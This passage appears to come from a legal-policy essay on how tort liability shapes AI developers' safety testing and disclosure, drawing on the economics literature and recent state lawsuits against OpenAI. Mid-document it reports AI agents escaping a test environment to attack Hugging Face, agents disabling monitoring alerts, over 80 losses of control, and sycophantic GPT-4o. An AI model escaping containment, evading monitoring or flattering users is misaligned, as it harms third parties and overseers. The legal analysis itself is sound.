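Wagner's argument applies best to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes. When an injury follows exposure immediately, or a rare disease has only one likely cause, victims can usually prove the cause without the manufacturer's research. The hospital attack is an immediate harm, and a safety study would not show which model the attacker used, so OpenAI would gain less from ignorance than a chemical maker would. A chatbot that gradually damaged some users' mental health would be much closer to Wagner's case, because the company's research might be the only good evidence of the cause.

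Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. If they succeed, r falls and ignorance costs them even less.

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), argues that AI has an especially bad version of this problem. People are fairly good at predicting each other, but AI systems fail in ways that few people would guess. Researchers found that one image classifier had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background, and a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Developers of closed systems have the access and computing power to find such failures before anyone gets hurt, so they are the best able to make AI harms foreseeable, but they have the least incentive to do so.

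The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish system cards or similar reports that describe tests of how their systems could go wrong, so Rane overstates how little they disclose by saying that they publish no such testing. The incentive problem is therefore more likely to affect which tests companies run and how much detail they publish. Safeguard removal differs from Rane's examples because the attacker produces the dangerous behaviour on purpose and anyone with the weights can study how easily it happens.

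### Learning under different rules

Economists have studied which liability rules give companies an incentive to learn about their risks. The main early work is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarises Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to acquire the socially optimal amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

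A company that knows how much damage an accident would do can spend more on precautions where the danger is large and less where it is small. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it gets the full benefit of targeting its precautions better.

Under negligence law, whether a company benefits from ignorance depends on what courts count as careless. If a court considers only whether the company took appropriate care given what it knew, learning about a danger raises the standard the company must meet. If the court also considers whether the company should have found out more, ignorance can itself be careless. The doctrine of constructive knowledge moves American law towards this stricter test, but only as far as plaintiffs can prove what a careful company would have discovered.

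Negligence rules can also encourage companies to seek information rather than avoid it. In another 1992 paper that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence gives people too much reason to acquire information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability completely. A developer might therefore pay for extra research to learn exactly how much care is enough.

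Insurance can leave a company better off not knowing whether its activity is dangerous. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find this under both strict liability and negligence, even though they assume that information is free. A company that has not investigated can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk, and so share with others the risk that its activity is dangerous. If it investigates and gets bad news, it faces higher costs for precautions and insurance, and can no longer insure itself against the bad news.

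Some evidence suggests that insurance does absorb liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and that researchers found only thirteen cases over 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay personally. But insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can charge more after a bad year. The theory also assumes that the people causing the risk dislike uncertainty, and uncertainty may matter less to a very large company than to a small one. Some states also do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so the developer would still bear that part of the disclosure penalty.

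### Does transparency lower a developer's exposure?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that candour is already in a developer's interest because "transparency reduces liability exposure for responsible developers". They support this with comparisons from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity.

Research with judges, attorneys and insurers found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. However, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident. AI developers have no such cap, so the finding may not apply to them.

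In aviation, software makers must document their work so that regulators can audit it. Every company has to do this, so none singles itself out by being candid, and giving records to a regulator is different from publishing them. In cybersecurity, coordinated disclosure gives a software maker time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it, but an open-weight developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

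In the healthcare example, by contrast, a manufacturer might reasonably conclude that opacity lowers its exposure to liability. Patients injured in treatment that involved AI often cannot show whether the doctor or some part of the AI system was at fault, and the manufacturer benefits when they cannot prove what went wrong. Kierans and colleagues treat this difficulty as a reason for more transparency, and for the patients it is a good one.

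None of the four comparisons measures whether open companies paid less in damages than secretive ones. Kierans and colleagues also explain how candour can increase a company's liability. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, they say, courts could treat voluntary AI standards as the measure of reasonable care. For instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt any generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. If a company publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and promises to follow such standards but has no such plan, it strengthens the case against itself.

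Records should lower p if they show that a company found a danger and dealt with it, and raise p if they show that it found the danger and did nothing. In the invented example, publishing is already better than withholding, but it is better than not studying only if it brings p below 0.4, which is a large reduction to expect from good records. The advice in *Catastrophic Liability* is therefore sound for a company that is going to test anyway, but it gives a company much less reason to start testing if it hasn't already.

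### Strict liability

Strict liability makes what the company knew much less important. Suppose the company must pay whenever its model causes an injury, so that p, c and r all become 1. It then costs the company $10 million not to study the risk, $10 million to publish its findings, and $13.5 million to withhold them if courts still punish concealment. If publishing reduces h at all, it becomes the cheapest choice. If it cuts h to 1.5 percent, the company saves $2.5 million, and victims' losses fall by the same amount.

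In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already carries strict liability. This would be a large change, because negligence is the dominant rule in accident law and courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

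Weil also worries about disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had been running such a risk, Weil would let courts award punitive damages that reflect the disaster that might have happened. This could again penalize developers for disclosing risks, because the court would have to estimate how large a risk the developer had taken, and the developer's own published tests would be obvious evidence.

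Under strict liability, plaintiffs must still prove causation, so it does little about the kind of ignorance that Wagner described. It also makes careful developers pay for harms they could not reasonably have prevented, which could discourage open releases whose benefits go mostly to other people. And a company with few assets can ignore any liability that exceeds them.

Making a company pay for its customers' injuries can also encourage disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, considered customers who can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. A company that must pay for their injuries wants them to take such precautions, so it has a reason to reveal even bad news. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every attack would probably want hospitals to know what to prepare for.

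### A duty to test

Courts or legislators could instead treat a failure to test as careless in itself, which would raise r. In the invented example, not studying is no longer cheaper than publishing once r reaches 0.6. Withholding findings would also become more expensive, because a company that tested in secret cannot easily prove that it tested without revealing what it found.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues for a reform that would make companies rigorously investigate the widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know. The proposal builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a defendant pay for research into the harm.

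It is hard to decide how much testing is enough. Polinsky and Shavell point out that federal safety rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A fixed list of AI tests would probably have similar gaps, and companies would have little reason to run tests that weren't on it. If juries decided instead, they might conclude in hindsight that the one test a company skipped was obviously necessary.

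### Credit for disclosure

Rane would use legal presumptions, which a court accepts unless the other side produces evidence against them. One would be that AI behaves less predictably than people, and another that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut them with published analyses of how its system behaves, independent tests on realistic uses, and data and code that others can check. Where trade secrets or national security are a concern, the developer could show the data and code only to trusted third parties. Rane would also require a fresh review before anyone put a tested system to a new use.

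This would give some protection to developers that disclose and remove it from those that stay silent. Fairly small changes in p and r would then make publishing less expensive than not studying. If p fell to 0.5 and r rose to 0.55, publishing would cost $5.0 million and not studying would cost $5.5 million.

A court would still have to judge the quality of what a developer published. Rane asks for analyses covering the full scope of a system's behaviour, which nobody can provide for a general-purpose language model. If courts accepted less, developers might choose tests they expected to pass.

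Reducing a company's liability because it disclosed a risk can also be unfair to victims. Rane suggests that a carmaker might publish data showing that its self-driving cars do not always avoid pedestrians, hoping to bear less responsibility for later accidents. This makes sense if a city reads the data and keeps the cars away from crowded streets, but much less if nobody acts on the data and a car hits someone who has never seen it. Disclosure should therefore count as evidence that a company acted carefully, but it should not excuse the company for releasing something it had reason to think was too dangerous.

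### Mandatory disclosure

If a law makes companies publish what they find, they can't legally withhold it, and a candid company no longer stands out from its rivals. But companies can still choose not to look for risks, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a disclosure requirement can make that choice more attractive.

An example with invented figures shows how the argument works. Suppose each company's product causes either no harm or $10 of expected harm per unit, with equal probability, and half the companies have tested theirs. If disclosure is voluntary, companies with good results announce them and companies with bad results stay silent. For every company hiding a bad result, two others are silent because they never tested. Customers cannot tell them apart, so they assume an average harm of $6.67 per unit from any silent company. A company with a bad result gains by hiding among the untested,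 while an untested company loses because customers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Both effects encourage testing, since a company that tests can announce a good result and hide a bad one.

If disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent company has not tested, and assume a harm of $5. A company that tests and gets a bad result must disclose a harm of $10, which makes testing less attractive, so fewer companies do it. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the public loses more from hidden bad results or from tests that are never run. When demand is linear, a company under mandatory disclosure captures only half the social value of the information it gets from testing, so it tends to test too little.

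The companies in these models fear losing customers, not being sued. Under the models' negligence rule, every company takes proper care and never has to pay damages, so a disclosed finding never becomes evidence. The people harmed are also buyers, who can refuse a risky product, unlike the injured hospital patient.

But lawsuits can produce a similar result. Suppose that lawyers seldom obtain withheld findings (d = 0.2), and that testing is worth $1.5 million to the developer because it improves the product. Testing in secret then costs a net $3.8 million, compared with $4.0 million for not testing, so the developer tests and withholds the findings. If the law requires publication, the net cost of testing rises to $4.5 million, and the developer stops testing. The public still learns nothing, and the developer no longer learns about the weakness.

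Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. It cannot, but even an imperfect testing requirement would help. A statute that requires AI developers to disclose their findings is likely to work better if it also specifies what they must test.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault, which removes much of the penalty for revealing what a company knew.

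The directive also makes secrecy and ignorance less useful to companies. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so this should raise d considerably. When technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This helps with the problem Wagner identified, where the victim loses because nobody did the research.

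Courts still consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product when they decide whether it is defective, and a company's own study of misuse could be evidence of what use to expect. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a company can also escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence does not depend on what the company itself knew, but a published finding makes it very hard to use.

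It is less clear how much the directive would help someone injured after an attacker removes a model's safeguards. A company cannot reduce what it owes merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. But the directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, and a developer would probably argue that removing the safeguards was a substantial modification. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Developers of some open-weight models may claim this exemption, though a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers would have a weaker case.

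Claimants who fall outside the directive must rely on national law, where they will often have to prove fault. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims. Kierans and colleagues explain that it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to give safety documents to regulators, but it doesn't give injured people access to them. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, too early for the new product rules to cover that release. A patient injured by an altered copy in Europe might therefore still need the company's study to help prove fault.

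## What AI developers' disclosures have led to so far

Several American states have sued OpenAI over incidents, and their lawyers quote the company's statements about danger. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced around 80 injury and state lawsuits in the United States, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

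No known lawsuit yet concerns an open-weight model whose safeguards were removed by a third party. The state cases concern ChatGPT, which runs on computers OpenAI controls, and experimental models that OpenAI was testing. These cases still show which disclosures lawyers find useful and what lawyers try to prove with them.

### California and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The attack involved hundreds of them and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

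The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively to finish a task. It alleges that OpenAI still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

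OpenAI's earlier warnings about cyberattacks are the weaker part of the argument that the attack was foreseeable, because a company can believe that AI will help hackers without knowing that its own test environment is insecure. The state alleges more specifically that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out and were misusing other people's computers. If true, this would show that the attack was foreseeable even if OpenAI had never published anything about cyberattacks.

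California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair and deceptive business practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights the whole community shares. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the other state suits treat ChatGPT users as the main victims of these incidents, because OpenAI allegedly deceived them. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public at large as the victims. Its suit is therefore the closest real case to that of the hospital patient, who also never used the model.

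In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California nuisance case, a state appeals court required proof that paint makers actually knew lead paint was hazardous when they promoted it for use inside homes. The evidence against Sherwin-Williams included a 1900 company publication that called white lead a deadly poison. If judges apply the same test to OpenAI, its warnings could matter more than in an ordinary negligence case, where it is enough that a company should have known of the danger.

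### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state included that figure in its complaint.

How much the number helps the state depends on the incidents' dates and details, which the state does not give when introducing it. Losses of control before July would show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones would show only that the problem continued. The incidents may also differ greatly in seriousness. In October OpenAI said that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

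The admission is also a poor example of a penalty for publishing, because OpenAI made it to an investigator who could issue subpoenas. A state attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, while a private plaintiff has to wait for discovery, so a company has less chance of hiding an unpublished finding from a state than from an injured person.

Bonta's complaint also cites two findings that OpenAI chose to publish, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. About a month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

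Neither publication can show what OpenAI expected in July, and they would be of limited use to someone suing for damages over the July attack. But California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, so it has to show that the danger persists, and a recent admission is better evidence of that than an old one. A company that investigates an accident and publishes its findings can therefore strengthen a state's case for controlling the company.

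### Testing with the safeguards off

When OpenAI announced the July attack, it explained that the agents had run without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. Within two weeks, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states quoted this explanation as evidence in a letter to the company dated 4 August, along with a commentator's view that it was a long way of saying there were no guardrails. California now alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it experiments with its models.

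This allegation could discourage useful research if courts gave it much weight. Any developer that repeated the gpt-oss study, which depended on removing the model's refusals, would be doing what California describes.

The states have a stronger complaint about containment. The officials wrote in August that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated. A court could hold a developer responsible for that failure without suggesting that it should have left the filters on. A ruling about containment would make tests with safeguards removed more expensive to run safely, but a ruling against turning off the filters would make those tests legally risky however well the developer ran them.

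Not knowing about the attack did not protect OpenAI either. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and California cites this as proof of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

### The charge of concealment

California accuses OpenAI of concealment as well as of knowing the risks. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

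It says that OpenAI then obstructed the investigation. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Vinyas writes that if this is true, it is hard to believe OpenAI's public statements about the importance of transparency are sincere. So far the allegation is one side's account of a dispute over documents, and companies often contest how much a subpoena requires.

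These accusations give a company a reason to disclose more, because they would make it liable for both false reassurance and silence. They also suggest that reassurance carries more legal risk than warning. A false assurance can break consumer protection law by itself, while a warning helps to prove that the company knew of a risk, and the state must then connect that knowledge to a failure of care. A cautious lawyer reading this complaint might leave the alarming test results in a system card and cut the paragraph promising that the safeguards work.

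OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

The first half of this reply could help either side. OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors if every lab has the problem, but if every lab had identified it before July, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In the second half, OpenAI offers its publications as evidence of responsible conduct. The state offers some of the same publications as evidence of danger, and a judge or jury could reasonably accept both arguments.

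### Florida's use of a technical report

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and a mass shooting. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows why public statements are so useful at the start of a case. The state's lawyers assert OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge, and everything else only "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but cannot yet vouch for it.

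The clearest use of a safety disclosure concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI wrote in the model's technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. Florida quotes this as proof that OpenAI has known since at least 2023 that its product tells people how to do dangerous things.

Florida's quotation leaves out context. In the original passage, OpenAI explained that training with human feedback had made its models better behaved but still unreliable on unsafe requests. Elsewhere in the report, it said that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content. A jury that heard the surrounding text might conclude that OpenAI had found a problem and reduced it, but the quoted sentence would still show that the company knew the problem remained.

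Florida relies more loosely on an April 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that one version of its GPT-4o model had become too flattering and gave supportive but insincere answers. The state applies this admission to the version used by several people who later died, including 16-year-old Adam Raine. But the post concerned an update that OpenAI released in late April and quickly withdrew, and Raine had died two weeks before its release. Earlier versions may have had the same problem, but the post does not establish that. Developers change their models often, so a candid statement about one version can easily be used as evidence about another.

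Some of the candid statements Florida cites came from outside official publications. They include an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, that the testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed", and an open letter in which former employees of AI companies warned that the companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Florida also quotes Altman's remarks over the years about AI ending the world, but these are weak evidence of whether OpenAI foresaw that a chatbot would encourage a particular teenager's suicide. A company that stopped publishing safety research could still face much of this evidence.

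Florida also accuses OpenAI of withholding the dangers of ChatGPT from consumers, although it quotes a public report in which OpenAI described one of them. The state implies that families and students do not read technical reports, and that the advertisements they do see did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If courts accept this argument, a disclosure written for experts will be evidence of what the company knew but will not count as a warning to the people at risk. A developer could avoid that result by putting the same information where ordinary users will see it.

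Florida's consumer protection law also reduces the benefit of staying silent. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Proof that the company actually knew would strengthen the state's case, but these penalties don't require it.

### The October lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They argue that the harms to teenagers and the harms to the public from rogue agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the accusation as one of failing to adequately disclose known risks. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,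 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also brought consumer protection claims.

A company facing these claims can hardly conclude that it should have disclosed less. But the remedies the states want would affect testing and publication in different ways. Vinyas reports that the states' demands range from requiring OpenAI to disclose incidents to stopping it from evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models and $10,000 per violation, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. An order to disclose incidents would stop the developer from withholding them. A ban on testing might prevent another escape, but it would also keep the developer from finding out what its models can do.

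### The Raine family and the cost of one comparison

When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, they made unusually precise use of the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI had published less than three weeks earlier. The card included results for GPT-4o, the older model Raine had used.

GPT-4o scored 100 percent on correctly handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single request, but 73.5 percent when the tests were longer conversations. Raine had talked to ChatGPT for months, and his parents argued that the gap between the scores showed how badly OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before releasing it.

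OpenAI published these figures after Raine's death, so they do not show that it knew about the weakness while he was alive. They support a claim that it should have known, because a better test was possible and gave a much worse result. OpenAI could have described GPT-5 without reporting how the older model performed on the harder test, and most readers would not have noticed. If liability does change what developers publish, it may lead them to omit results like these, and such omissions would be almost impossible to detect from the published card.

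In the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI has denied responsibility and cited its published safety results in its defense. The Raines later amended their complaint to include OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, arguing that successive versions had weakened the instructions on suicide. A large part of the reason for publishing such rules is to let researchers and the public check how a developer's policies change.

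### No ruling on the central question yet

Plaintiffs in these lawsuits treat disclosures as important evidence, but it is too early to know whether judges will agree. The main state cases are only weeks or months old, and a complaint contains only accusations. The first useful ruling may come in Florida's case. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the lawsuit as under deliberation. A judge deciding such a request usually has to assess the strength of the state's evidence long before a trial.

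OpenAI probably could not have avoided the California case by saying less. Hugging Face discovered the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. The attack itself gave the state a reason to sue, though OpenAI's candor also provided better quotations and the number of other incidents.

### Whether companies are disclosing less

The best-known measure of openness among AI developers has fallen since 2024. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, which shows that companies can still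 choose to disclose a lot.

The index is weak evidence about the effect of liability on disclosure. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies between editions. Part of the earlier rise came from the exercise itself, because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information in 2024. The score also combines many kinds of disclosure, most of which would be useless to an injured person's lawyer. For example, a company would lose points if it stopped reporting how much computing power it used, but that information is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

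Training data is a better test, because a list of sources can be direct evidence of copyright infringement. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed the model's training data sources and the share from each. Books made up 4.5 percent, and part of that came from a collection called Books3. Other researchers had already written that Books3 came from a website of pirated books. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and another author sued Meta, and their complaint relied on Meta's list.

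Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available online data. In 2024 Meta reported that about half of Llama 3's training data was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent was code and 8 percent was in languages other than English, but it still did not name the sources. In 2025 it published a short description of the broad categories of data used to train Llama 4.

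The timing does not quite fit the explanation that Meta learned from the lawsuit, because the company must have decided most of what to put in the Llama 2 paper before the authors sued. Meta could already have been worried about copyright, since artists and writers had begun suing other AI companies that year.

Internal documents are more direct evidence of Meta's motives. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported from filings in the Kadrey case that a Meta product director had recommended using LibGen, another library of pirated books, and had listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. This is probably the clearest evidence that fear of a lawsuit has influenced what an AI developer tells the public, and it came out only because of discovery.

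Meta's disclosure of its training sources may not tell us much about the liability risk of publishing safety findings. A copyright owner has to prove that Meta copied the work without permission or a valid defense, but not that Meta foresaw any harm. A list of training sources comes close to proving the copying. A safety study leaves the plaintiff with much more to prove, so a company has less reason to fear publishing one. The disclosure exposed Meta to years of litigation, but Meta won the main ruling in June 2025, when the judge held that its training was fair use on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented.

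### Lawyers and Meta's research on teenagers

In another case against Meta, the District of Columbia sued the company over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on young people, and asked for messages between Meta's lawyers and its researchers. Meta said the messages were confidential legal advice. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold some of them, because the confidentiality of legal advice does not cover advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. She found that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability.

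Meta answered that these were routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research. The judge was deciding a dispute over evidence, not whether Meta had broken the law, and the standard of proof was lower than at trial. Even so, her ruling is good evidence that legal advice can reach researchers while they are still writing up their results. (Lawyers have a similar influence on reports about cybersecurity breaches, discussed in the section on privilege.)

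In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave journalists and Congress internal research suggesting that Instagram harmed some teenage girls, and the coverage was extremely damaging. Some of Meta's later caution may have been about headlines and congressional hearings as much as lawsuits. Keeping research private did not keep Meta out of court. In August 2026 it settled claims by nearly every state for what Fortune reports as $18 billion, although the settlement covered far more than its handling of research.

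### Other reasons to say less

Companies often give reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to lawsuits. In the GPT-4 technical report, which Florida quotes, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, training data or training methods, citing competition and the safety implications of such powerful models. Competition is a believable reason to hide a training method that a rival could copy, but a much less convincing reason to hide a test that the model failed, unless the company expects to lose customers over it.

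Fear of helping attackers is a better reason than fear of liability for withholding some safety findings, particularly those about how to remove safeguards. But it mostly justifies leaving out the method. A developer can report that it succeeded in removing a model's safeguards, and how dangerous the altered model was, without explaining how it removed them.

Speed and cost also affect what developers publish. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and published a short one about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both releases came before the Raine suit and the later wave of state cases against OpenAI. A company racing to release a model may not finish the paperwork even if nobody could sue it.

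There is also considerable evidence that developers have not generally retreated from disclosure. After Florida had sued OpenAI and other states had quoted its account of the July attack, the company disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring and then published its research on supervision. Anthropic faced copyright suits throughout 2024 and 2025, but its report on Claude 3 in 2024 was about 40 pages and its system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 was about 120. If fear of liability were the main influence on these companies, they would probably have stopped publishing embarrassing safety results by now.

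Fear of liability can affect even a long report, because a developer can include fifty pages of harmless results and leave out one damaging comparison. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so some of what they publish is no longer voluntary. The evidence fits a modest effect on particular details better than a collapse in disclosure. It is strongest for training data, where disclosure comes closest to proving the plaintiff's case.

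### How to isolate the effect of lawsuits

Comparing how much a company published before and after a lawsuit would not be enough, because competition and regulation change over the same period. A better study would compare topics as well as companies. Suppose a complaint quotes a developer's results on self-harm but not its results on biological weapons. If the lawsuit makes the developer more cautious, its reporting on self-harm should fall further than its reporting on biology, and the gap should be wider than at a similar developer that nobody sued. The estimated effect is

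(Sₛ − S_b) − (Uₛ − U_b)

where S is the change in the share of test results that the sued developer publishes, U is the same change at the other developer, and the small letters stand for self-harm and biology.

To take invented figures, the sued developer's share might fall by 30 percentage points for self-harm and 10 for biology, while the other developer's falls by 10 for self-harm and does not change for biology. The fall for self-harm exceeds the fall for biology by 20 points at the sued developer and by 10 at the other, so the estimated effect of the lawsuit is a fall of 10 points. This assumes that without the lawsuit the gap between the two topics would have changed equally at both companies. The calculation would probably underestimate the effect, because the second developer's lawyers can also read the complaint and may become more cautious about self-harm results.

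The data would be hard to obtain. Calculating the share of results a company publishes requires knowing how many it did not publish, and only the company and perhaps its auditors have that count. Researchers would also need to know how many tests the company ran, because a company that responds to a lawsuit by dropping its most worrying tests could publish every remaining result and appear perfectly open.

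An experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give the same draft safety paper to lawyers and managers who approve publications at AI companies, and randomly vary what they tell each participant about the law. One group would read that plaintiffs can use the paper in court, another that they cannot, and a third that plaintiffs would get the results in discovery anyway. Differences between the groups' edits would show which passages people remove because of liability, although people may behave differently when no real lawsuit is at stake.

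## The rule that keeps later safety fixes out of evidence

Suppose that after the hospital attack OpenAI makes its next open-weight model harder to alter, or stops releasing weights. The patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury about the change, to argue that OpenAI could have done the same thing earlier and prevented the injury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 usually stops the lawyer from making that argument. It applies to subsequent remedial measures, meaning fixes that would have made an earlier harm less likely.

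Rule 407 keeps juries from treating a later safety fix as an admission of fault. Most courts do not apply it to safety findings, because they do not regard a finding as a fix, but the rule is an obvious model for anyone who wants to protect candid findings.

### What stays out and what comes in

A plaintiff may not use a later fix to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning or instruction. Courts define a fix broadly. According to *Subsequent Remedial Contractual Measures* (Sheppard, 2022), they have treated new warnings, modified designs, changed company policies and even disciplinary hearings as remedial measures.

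The judge may still admit the fix for other purposes, such as impeachment, which means undermining what a witness has said. The plaintiff can also use the fix to prove who owned or controlled the thing that caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes the point being proved. Suppose an OpenAI engineer testified that nobody could have made gpt-oss harder to alter. The patient's lawyer could then show the jury a harder-to-alter model that OpenAI released six months later. OpenAI could probably avoid this by conceding that the precaution was possible and arguing that its drawbacks made it unreasonable.

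Jurors may use evidence of a later fix for purposes other than the one it was admitted for. Chao (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, tested this with more than 1,700 mock jurors, who watched videos of two fictional trials, one about a woman who fell down a steep staircase and one about an injured snowboarder who blamed the board's design. Plaintiffs in both won more often when jurors learned that the defendant had later made the staircase or the board safer. Telling jurors to use this evidence only for a limited purpose had a statistically significant effect only when the judge also explained why, and then only in the staircase case.

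In the snowboard case, jurors who heard about the safer design awarded lower net damages, so the plaintiff's case was worth about the same on average with or without that evidence. Chao suspects they viewed the company more favorably because it had fixed its product. Viscusi's mock jurors were also more lenient when they heard about safety improvements.

### A Victorian rule and its 1997 extension

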